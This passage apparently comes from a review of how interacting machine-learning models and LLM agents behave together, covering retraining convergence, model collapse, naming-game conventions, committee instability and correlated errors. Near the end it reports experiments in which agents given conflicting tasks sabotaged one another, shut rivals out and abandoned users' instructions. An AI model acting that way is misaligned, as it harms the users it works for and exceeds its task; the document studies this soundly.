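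Some competing learners do settle into stable strategies. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, studied two identical banks that choose between two lending policies and shift towards whichever pays better. Each policy sets an interest rate and a minimum credit score. The banks converge from almost any starting point, although some cases require a small enough learning rate. They may still end up with different policies, depending on where they began.

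### Guarantees for many models

Narang and colleagues gave a condition that guarantees repeated retraining converges. A model's sensitivity is how far its best fit can move when the deployed models change by one unit. If the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and retraining approaches it at a steady rate. For the traffic apps this number is 0.4n, so the condition holds for two apps, where retraining does converge, and fails for three, where it does not.

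A test based on a single combined sensitivity can be too strict when each model affects only a few others. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) replaces that number with a matrix that records how strongly each model's deployment can move the best fit of every other model. Retraining converges if the spectral radius of the matrix is below 1, which resembles the small-gain condition for networks. Suppose ten apps form a ring in which each affects only the next, with strength 0.4. Their combined sensitivity is 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26, which fails the older test. But the spectral radius is 0.4, so retraining converges.

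No such general guarantee is possible above 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed noisy systems in which every learner that sees only its own data keeps accumulating losses for a period, whatever method it uses. Pooling the data would not help in these systems. But as with the small-gain condition, failing the test does not prove that a system is unstable.

The matrix is also hard to measure. Each entry describes how one developer's model would have changed if another developer had deployed a different model. Nobody observes this counterfactual, and it is hard to infer from how the two models actually changed, because an outside shock can move both at once. It is still unclear whether estimates of the spectral radius predict instability in practice.

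*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic result by changing what counts as stable. It assumes that every developer uses a *no-regret* method, meaning that its average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Picking one of the rounds so far at random, and using all the models that were running in that round, gives a mixture that is close to stable, in the sense that no developer could have done noticeably better on the resulting data with one fixed model. The result holds for any number of models, however strongly they influence the data.

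Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret method for many common problems. If the three traffic apps did this, their successive forecasts would be 5, 4, 4.6, 4.56 and 4.55 minutes. Averaging over the whole history has the same effect as setting η to 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, so the steps eventually become small enough for the forecasts to settle, however many apps there are. The theorem does not contradict the chaos result, because the learning rate in that result never shrinks.

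A model can be stable in this sense even if the outcomes never settle. Farina and Perdomo recall an example with one model, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Retraining on the full history brings the prediction close to one half, but the outcome keeps flipping between 0 and 1. A stable model can also perform badly, in the worst cases with the highest possible loss.

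### Generative models trained on one another's output

Generative models produce text and images that may later become training data. When one model trains repeatedly on only its own output, its quality falls, a decline that researchers call *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand, a model that reproduces this rate perfectly still has a 37 per cent chance of omitting it from its next thousand documents. If the fact is omitted, a successor that trains only on those documents cannot recover it.

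How serious this is depends on whether developers keep the old data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes later analyses, which found that the most severe results depend on strong assumptions, such as discarding all earlier data. When developers instead add each new batch to the existing data, the new errors of generation t have a weight of only 1/t. The total variance of these errors is then the first generation's variance multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. An earlier survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a related proof that retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

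When several models train on each other's output, each also learns indirectly from data it never had. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, argue that this is the realistic case, because developers reuse their old data and add new data from an internet that contains many models' output. In their theory, each developer gives a weight α to the pooled output of all the models and the remaining weight to the original human data, some of which is private. A model whose own data don't cover part of a problem can then learn that part from the others.

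Suppose two models' original data lead them to answers a distance D apart, and both retrain on a mix of that data and a shared pool, with the pool making up a share α. After the first retraining, only their original data can keep them apart, and the gap shrinks to (1 − α)D. Each round also adds a random error to the models' average and carries over a share α of the error already accumulated. The variance of the total error levels off at 1.33 times that of a single round's error when α = 0.5, and at 5.3 times when α = 0.9. It grows without limit only when α = 1 and no original data remain, as Vu and colleagues also found in their more general model.

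So a supply of human data can prevent collapse without preserving the differences between models. At α = 0.5, the errors stay small, but the gap between models shrinks by half.

Vu and colleagues tested this with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Facebook. They fine-tuned one copy on science questions, one on school mathematics and one on grade-school science, then retrained all three for 15 generations. Without pooled data, the first model's loss on the second model's task was about 3, compared with about 2 for the second model. With half the weight on pooled data, both had a loss of about 2, so the first model had improved and the two had become alike. Losses rose as α approached 1.

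Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared one model with groups of several. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then pooled, shuffled and redistributed the output for ten rounds. They scored each model by how well it predicted the original text. A single model had the best average over the first few rounds because it had the most data, but then deteriorated quickly. Four models did best over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly and improved.

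Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round also reduced the damage, but less than dividing the data among more models did. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, groups of one or two models collapsed faster, and the advantage of having more models grew.

This is compatible with the finding that pooled training makes models alike, because Hodel and West varied the number of models and measured their accuracy, not whether the models stayed different from one another. Both experiments used models far smaller than those now in use, and neither reproduced the filtering that developers apply to web data, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for the size of the effects.

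Losing the differences between models matters for an ensemble even when every model improves. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, a tester who scored each model separately would record three successes.

### When a more accurate model makes the system worse

Retraining can also do harm when no model's output feeds back into that model. Suppose one model estimates distances 2 metres too long, another estimates them 2 metres too short, and a third averages the two. The average is correct. If a developer retrains the first model to remove its error, the average becomes 1 metre too short.

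Retraining the third model would solve this problem, but retraining does not always work. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes one model more accurate but leaves a model that depends on it less accurate, even after the dependent model has been retrained.

One cause is the loss of complementary information. Suppose two filters sort 50 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Both catch all the spam, but the first also flags 15 legitimate messages and the second flags 10 different ones. A third model that blocks only what both filters flag makes no mistakes. If the first filter's developer replaces it with a copy of the second, its errors fall from 15 to 10, but both filters now flag the same 10 legitimate messages. The filters' outputs no longer distinguish these messages from spam, so retraining the third model cannot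 reduce its mistakes below 10.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates the *disparity*, the shift of each point between them, from which the system calculates distance. Other models use these distances to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the first model on disparity instead of distance reduced its average test error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet after retraining, one car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (higher is better), and another's fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

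The average error did not show that the new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but less accurate farther away, where most of the cars were.

That cannot explain why one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to distant pedestrians in the training data, whose outlines had become noisier, making it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

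With perfect disparity values, the first car detector scored 68.06, far above either result, so these losses do not mean that upstream accuracy is harmful in general. The effect of an update depends on which errors it removes and which it adds. The developer of the disparity model, looking only at its average test error, would have approved the change.

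## Agents that act on a memory of one another's outputs

Retraining takes time, but language-model agents can change one another's behaviour within a single conversation. A language model's output depends on its *context*, the text it receives beforehand, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. When one agent's message enters another agent's context, it changes what the second agent is likely to write, and the reply then enters the first agent's context. The models' weights (the numbers set by training) don't change, so clearing the contexts removes the effect unless the agents have saved some of the text elsewhere.

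Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls this process mutual in-context learning and represents it with a simple model. Each agent holds a probability for every possible name of an object. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a name drawn from its probabilities, and a listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards certainty in that name. Suppose that eight agents all give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5, and that α is 0.2. If the first speaker says "cat", the listener's probability for "cat" rises to 0.6. This raises the group's average to 0.5125, so the next speaker is slightly more likely to say "cat" than "dog".

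Nothing pulls the average back to 0.5. Chance moves it up and down until nearly all the agents use the same name, and then little variation remains to move it. If the agents could send their full probabilities instead of a single word, a group that began at 0.5 would stay there. Agents can therefore reach agreement without any preference or evidence, and Tanaka warns against treating agreement as a sign of collective reasoning.

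### A convention that no agent preferred

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a *naming game* of this kind. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. In every interaction, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximize its own points and a list of its last five interactions, including the letters it and its partners had picked. The prompt did not mention a population, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

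With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the populations settled on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached consensus.

Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have won about one run in ten if they were equivalent. The favourites differed between models. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a component test would have provided some warning, because agents with an empty memory already favoured certain letters. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the same test, as their first choices did not differ significantly from an even spread (p = 0.100 and 0.410, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as bias). The samples contained 4,500 and 10,000 choices, so a preference of two percentage points for one letter would probably have shown up. The evidence about the populations is weaker because it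 comes from only 20 runs for Llama 2 and 27 for Claude.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, no model showed a significant preference on its first choice, but populations chose M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. Single Llama 3 agents had picked M slightly less often than Q, 48.7 per cent of the time. Claude's populations chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so this result could be chance.

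Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how the preference arose in Llama 3.1. An agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. Neither habit favours one letter over the other, and in their second interaction agents still chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from half.

The asymmetry appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next with probability 0.848. With the letters in that memory swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q with the same probability, but this agent chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. The probability of choosing M averaged 0.70 over these two memories and 0.56 over the eight most likely memories at this stage.

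The preference then reinforces itself. Agents encounter M more often, so more of their matches involve M, and a match leads an agent to repeat the letter that matched.

### Was the bias there all along?

It is largely correct to say that each agent was biased from the start in how it responded to its memory, and that the test missed this because it used only an empty memory. A tester could find the asymmetry in a single copy of Llama 3.1 by giving it invented histories. The experiment therefore shows a coverage gap, in the sense used earlier, rather than showing that a population can acquire a bias with no basis in its members.

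Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, closed this gap for games with two words. Each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five interactions can take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 forms. The team gave a model every possible memory, recorded the probability of each answer, and simulated populations from the resulting table. The simulations closely matched populations of actual language models.

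A complete test of one agent can therefore predict what the population will do if someone also simulates the interaction. The simulation is needed because the table does not include how often each memory occurs, which depends on the other agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that giving equal weight to every memory in Llama 3.1's second interaction would wrongly predict a narrow win for Q.

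Testing an agent on every possible memory also quickly becomes impractical. With ten names instead of two, each interaction has 100 possible outcomes, and an agent has about 10 billion possible memories. When agents exchange ordinary text, nobody can list the possibilities. A tester then needs to know which memories the population tends to produce, and the obvious way to find out is to run the whole population together.

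The asymmetry does not seem to come only from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings as names. At first the model chose one string 50.6 per cent of the time, which is close to neutral, but by the second interaction it chose that string 63 per cent of the time.

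Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised a different objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They argued that because the naming game is well known, the models may have recognized it from their training data and reproduced the expected consensus. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that every model they asked interpreted the prompt as a game with one partner. A model that followed the best strategy for such a game would keep the first letter that succeeded, so different pairs would settle on different letters and no wider consensus would form.

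The reply does not rule out some influence from training data. But even if the models recognized the game, recognition would not explain why their populations preferred M to Q, which are equivalent in the game. For someone running a system of agents, this unexpected preference matters more than whether the agents invented the convention or recalled it.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adds that the experimenters supplied the motive for agreeing, because the prompt awarded points for it. The paper concludes that the game shows language models can sustain a convention when given a stake in it, but not which conventions they would form without one. However, consensus does not require points, since Tanaka's agents converged without any reward.

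### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues used their simulations to compare eleven pairs of words in populations of different sizes. Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where the agent had been neutral. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of two of the models converged on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

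The result became more predictable as populations grew. Above a threshold, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama populations often failed to reach consensus on two of the word pairs.

Tanaka's model explains why size has this effect. In a small group, a few chance choices can decide the winner. In a large one, chance largely averages out, and a weak preference shared by all the agents has time to take over. When each message contains one name, the probability that the favoured name wins is approximately

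1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α))

where N is the number of agents and h measures the preference. At h = 0.02, an otherwise neutral agent says "cat" 50.5 per cent of the time. With α = 0.5, "cat" then wins 58 per cent of the time in a group of eight, 72 per cent in a group of 24, and 98 per cent in a group of 100.

A component test could easily miss a preference this small. With 10,000 samples, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would fail to detect a deviation of half a percentage point more than 80 per cent of the time. An agent may therefore pass as neutral even though its preference is strong enough to decide the outcome for a hundred copies.

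Experiments with GPT-4o showed the same change. When eight agents chose between "cat" and "dog", the winner varied from run to run, but 800 agents consistently settled on "cat".

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a population agrees, it usually stays in agreement, so a convention is a steady state in the sense used earlier. To test how stable a convention is, Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that changed the convention.

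| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For comparison, laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent. The figures for models are rough, because each comes from three to ten runs. For every model except Llama 3, they also include only changes within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded given more time.

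The zero for Llama 3.1 is the clearest case of drift in the experiment. Every agent began with a memory of only successful matches on Q, and none was instructed to choose anything else, but the population still moved to M. The early responses suggest this happened because agents were about ten times as likely to switch from Q to M as from M to Q. After two successes with Q, an agent chose M about 1 per cent of the time, while after two successes with M, it chose Q about 0.1 per cent of the time.

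A single agent could overturn Q in a population of 48, and this could happen by accident. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe such agents as adversarial, but an agent with an outdated instruction to use one particular term would behave the same way.

### Larger groups and newer models

All four models in the original experiment are now old. The largest recent test, by De Marzo and colleagues, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, the team tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents saw every other agent's current choice and then chose again. Most models tended to follow the majority, although the prompt didn't ask them to and offered no reward for it.

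Agreement became very unlikely in groups larger than about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

This supports the general mechanism but does not replicate the naming game, because the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and could see the whole group. That difference may explain why group size had a different effect. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, where agents remember only their own encounters, larger populations mostly became more certain to choose a particular word, whereas De Marzo's groups stopped agreeing once they were large enough.

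More capable models generally kept their agreement in larger groups, so there is little reason to expect the tendency to disappear as models improve. But it is unknown how strongly the best models of late 2026 show the effect. Tanaka found the predicted effects of group size in GPT-4o and in Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in these naming experiments. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, published in October 2026, used the same four models as Flint and colleagues.

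### Committees that reach different decisions

The naming game has no right answer, and agents might be harder to sway on a real question. Shimao and colleagues studied five-agent committees that discussed policy questions on subjects such as health, immigration and climate. In each of the 20 rounds, every agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current views and the 15 most recent arguments. It then wrote its own argument and divided a total weight of 1 among three options. The committee's position is the average of the five agents' weights.

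To measure how far apart different runs are, Shimao and colleagues calculated the straight-line distance between the committee positions for every pair of runs at round t, and took the average:

D(t) = [2/(R(R − 1))] × Σ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖

Here R is the number of runs, pᵢ(t) is the committee's position in run i, and the sum covers each pair once. If one committee's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance between them is 0.14. The largest possible distance is 1.41, which occurs when each committee puts all its weight on a different option.

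The *divergence slope* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the natural logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A slope of λ means the distance is multiplied by about e^λ in each round, and by about e^(17λ) over the 17 rounds. A positive slope means the runs move apart.

The deterministic test, in which exact reruns gave identical transcripts, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It compared the original text of each scenario with ten light rephrasings and nine formatting changes. The slopes were positive in nearly every scenario, whether or not the agents had assigned roles.

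They also measured *decision fragility*, the share of the 20 versions that did not lead to the most common recommendation. At a fragility of 0.6, the most common recommendation appears in eight of the 20. Fragility was often, but not always, lower when the agents judged only once, without discussion, especially in the scenarios where it had been highest.

Part of the growing distance may come from repeated exposure to the altered wording rather than from sensitivity to initial conditions. The agents received the scenario again in every round, so the wording could have kept pushing them in the same direction. The comparison with a single judgement does not fully separate this effect from the effect of discussion.

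### Reruns of the same committee

In a separate experiment, Shimao and colleagues compared a committee of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini with a mixed committee of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They ran each kind of committee with and without roles such as chair or advocate for equity, and repeated exactly the same prompt about 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but the providers' online services can still give slightly different outputs at that setting. The table gives the divergence slopes for one health scenario, with the growth over 17 rounds in brackets.

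| Committee | No roles | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 0.0221 (1.5 times) | 0.0541 (2.5 times) |
| Mixed models | 0.0947 (5.0 times) | 0.0519 (2.4 times) |

Adding roles to the uniform committee raised the slope, and so did mixing the models. In the mixed committee with roles, the distance grew 2.4-fold, less than in the mixed committee without roles. If the two effects had added up, the slope with both changes would have been 0.127 and the distance would have grown more than eightfold. A designer therefore can't predict a committee's stability by testing each feature separately.

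Some of this growth may not involve amplification. If each round only adds a fresh random difference between runs and earlier differences persist unchanged, D(t) grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fitting method gives a slope of about 0.051. Only the mixed committee without roles has a slope clearly above that. Shimao and colleagues consider the reruns weaker evidence of amplification than the deterministic test, but stronger evidence that committees in actual use give unreliable results.

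Memory also affected the slope. In all four scenarios tested, the slope fell when each agent saw only the last three arguments (less than one round with five agents) instead of the last 15 (three full rounds). It also fell in both scenarios where Shimao and colleagues kept only one argument. These results fit the idea that agents amplify small differences by repeatedly responding to old arguments, although divergence did not always disappear.

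Removing the chair's role lowered the slope in all five scenarios tested, most clearly in two. The chair's task was to synthesize the discussion, so its summary may have passed small differences to all the agents at once.

Shimao and colleagues state that they have not proved chaos in the mathematical sense. They use the slope as a practical index of instability over 20 rounds. Chaos in a system of numbers concerns starting points that can be arbitrarily close together, but two different texts must differ by at least one character. The distance between committee positions also has a maximum, so it cannot keep growing exponentially.

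### Agreement within a run and divergence between runs

The results of the naming game and the committee experiments need not conflict, because they compare different things. In the naming game, agents within one population become more alike as they interact. The committee experiments find divergence between whole committees from separate runs, measured by D(t). Because D(t) uses each committee's average position, it does not reveal whether the members agree with one another.

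Agents within each group can come to agree while the groups move apart. Two groups may start with all their agents undecided between Q and M, so the distance between the groups is zero. If one group then settles on Q and the other on M, disagreement within each group has vanished and the distance between the groups is as large as it can be. The two essay-marking models behaved this way when their coupling was 0.5. They drew together, while a tiny starting error determined which of two levels they reached.

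Rewording the prompt might likewise affect which option wins without affecting whether the agents reach agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study in which rewording changed how strongly agents responded to one another but left the population's general behaviour similar.

Group size determines which problem a tester is likely to notice. In one set of simulations by Flint and colleagues, GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African". At the smallest of four population sizes, 63 per cent of runs settled on "African", so two runs chosen at random would disagree about 47 per cent of the time. At the largest, practically all the runs settled on "African", so two runs would almost never disagree.

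Repeating a run is therefore a good way to detect unpredictable decisions in a small group. In a large group, the outcome may be the same in every run and still differ from what a single agent would choose. To detect that difference, a tester has to compare the outcome with the intended one.

### Where long conversations end up

Conversations between models can also reach the same kind of ending from many different starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a finding that Anthropic published in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. The cause is still poorly understood. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive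 tone, which would mean a loop gain above 1.

Ko and Geiping looked for recurring end states in 20-turn debates, in which one agent supported a statement on a controversial topic and the other opposed it. They converted each message into 384 numbers representing its content, and subtracted the average for the topic to compare debates on different topics. When both agents ran on the same model, the debates began in a similar region of this 384-dimensional space but moved towards an area typical of the model. The same happened when neither agent had a side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar areas.

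The score Ko and Geiping use to show that these areas are separate is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points, and they interpret any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two sets always includes the spread of both, so the score exceeds 1 even if the sets overlap completely. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

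The style of the messages gives clearer support. Another language model rated how often each debater commented on the conversation itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 when debating a copy of itself, and the next highest model averaged 0.12. Models that debated Haiku also began commenting on the conversation more.

When two different models debated, their final messages were usually closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The distance shrank by 23.6 per cent on average, but the reduction ranged from 68 per cent for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

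These recurring end states are compatible with the unpredictable committee decisions, because a model may end debates in a characteristic way without always reaching the same conclusion. Ko and Geiping measured opinions separately with a questionnaire that each agent answered after every turn, and found no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral views whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept its strongly supportive stance throughout.

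In some debates, GPT agents became more supportive of the statement they were instructed to oppose. This is a practical problem for any system that relies on one agent to challenge another. Testing whether the challenger can argue its side at the start of a conversation does not show whether it will still hold that position after 20 turns, or how that depends on the other model.

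## Similar models acting on the same market or resource

Models can move a system in one direction without reading one another's messages. If many of them respond to a situation in the same way, their small deviations add up in whatever they share, such as a market, a server or a stock of goods.

Suppose 100 purchasing agents draw on one warehouse. Each orders an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and the warehouse can supply 1,060 a day. If the agents' deviations are independent, large orders mostly offset small ones, and the total has a standard deviation of only 30. Demand exceeds supply on about 2 per cent of days (assuming a normal distribution). If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is 99, and demand exceeds supply on about 27 per cent of days. A tester who examined one agent would record the same average and standard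 deviation in both cases.

The difference comes from the number of pairs. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for each pair. For n outputs that each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with every other output, this comes to nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The same expression equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, and adding models reduces only the second term. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of σ².

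| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.501 |

With ρ = 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of σ², however many models there are. A thousand such models average out their errors about as well as ten independent ones.

A constant bias does not average out. If each purchasing agent ordered 0.6 of a unit too much, demand would exceed supply on half of all days, even if the agents' deviations were independent. A tester would need about 200 orders from one agent to have a good chance of detecting a bias that small.

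*Correlated behaviour* is the tendency of components to err or act in the same direction at the same time. Because it is a property of the group and not of any single model, a tester has to estimate it by giving several models the same inputs and comparing their deviations.

### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Each could give any name to its *branch*, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. Two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35 per cent of the time.

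The same thing happened when the agents had more freedom. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate, the agents settled on one strategy and all chose betrayal at once, which lowered their total reward.

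The same tendency that harmlessly produces duplicate story titles can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Asking more often is a reasonable tactic for an agent that has the queue to itself, but in one run of this shared system, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

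Anthropic cautions that agents in real use will probably vary more than these did, because they will have different histories, and therefore different contexts, and won't all be Claude models. By the formula above, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 would cut the remaining variance in a large group to about a fifth. Anthropic still expects deployed agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, but these experiments didn't test that prediction.

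Agents that could communicate did sometimes divide up work well. Anthropic gave 45 of them a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, they developed specialities and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Agents working separately, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's discoveries were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods produced similar results per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

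Working on the same files was harder. When groups of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents built a game together, the share of proposed changes that were merged into the main code fell steeply as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

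### Groups that choose wrongly or work against each other

Similar agents can also reach a wrong conclusion together because they have the same facts. Anthropic tested this with a *hidden-profile task*, in which the facts everyone knows favour the worse of two options, while facts that only one member knows favour the better one. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes.

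Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. Adding agents with the same shared facts would not necessarily have helped, since the missing information was already in the group. Groups of people fail in a similar way, because discussion tends to settle on what everybody already knows.

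Agents still need to judge which colleagues to trust. In another experiment, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed at about 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Anthropic notes that making agents generally more sceptical would help with liars but make it harder for one member with decisive evidence to persuade a group.

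The most serious conflicts arose when similar agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on one server, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each task was legitimate by itself, but at most one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested, each lasting up to four hours.

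All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. In 98 per cent of Mythos 5 runs, the three agents eventually agreed to a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or never reached a settlement. In some other runs, all but one agent gave up.

The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent won by force before reversing its actions and agreeing to a truce. Some truces also left users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their original instructions.

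### Errors that no other model corrects

People often deal with several models in turn, for example when they apply to several employers. Suppose three employers each use a model that wrongly rejects two of the same ten good candidates. If the models reject different people, all ten still have a chance of a job, but if they all reject the same two, those two have none, even though each model's error rate is 20 per cent in both cases.

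Toups, Bommasani and colleagues call this *systemic failure* in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They looked for it in commercial services for speech recognition, facial emotion recognition and text sentiment analysis from 2020 to 2022, using three services for each task and eleven datasets in all. They compared how often all three services failed on the same item with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

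In one sentiment dataset, the three services had error rates of 11.0, 15.1 and 18.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 0.3 per cent of the texts, the product of the three rates. All three failed on 6.5 per cent, more than 20 times as many. In every dataset, systemic failure was more common than it would have been with independent errors.

The comparison does not explain why the errors coincided. Some items are hard for any model, and a mislabelled text counts as an error for every service that classifies it correctly. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. The services did not influence one another in these tests, so the finding concerns correlated behaviour, not drift.

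Improving one service did little to reduce the failures that all of them shared. Amazon's error rate on the same sentiment dataset fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It corrected 78 texts that the other two services also got wrong, but newly failed on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of systemic failures didn't change. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, the other services failed on 27 per cent of the items that a service could have corrected, but on only about 10 per cent of those it did correct.

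People can share errors too. In one comparison on skin disease images, board-certified dermatologists' results were more alike than the models' results. But the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' results showed no such difference.

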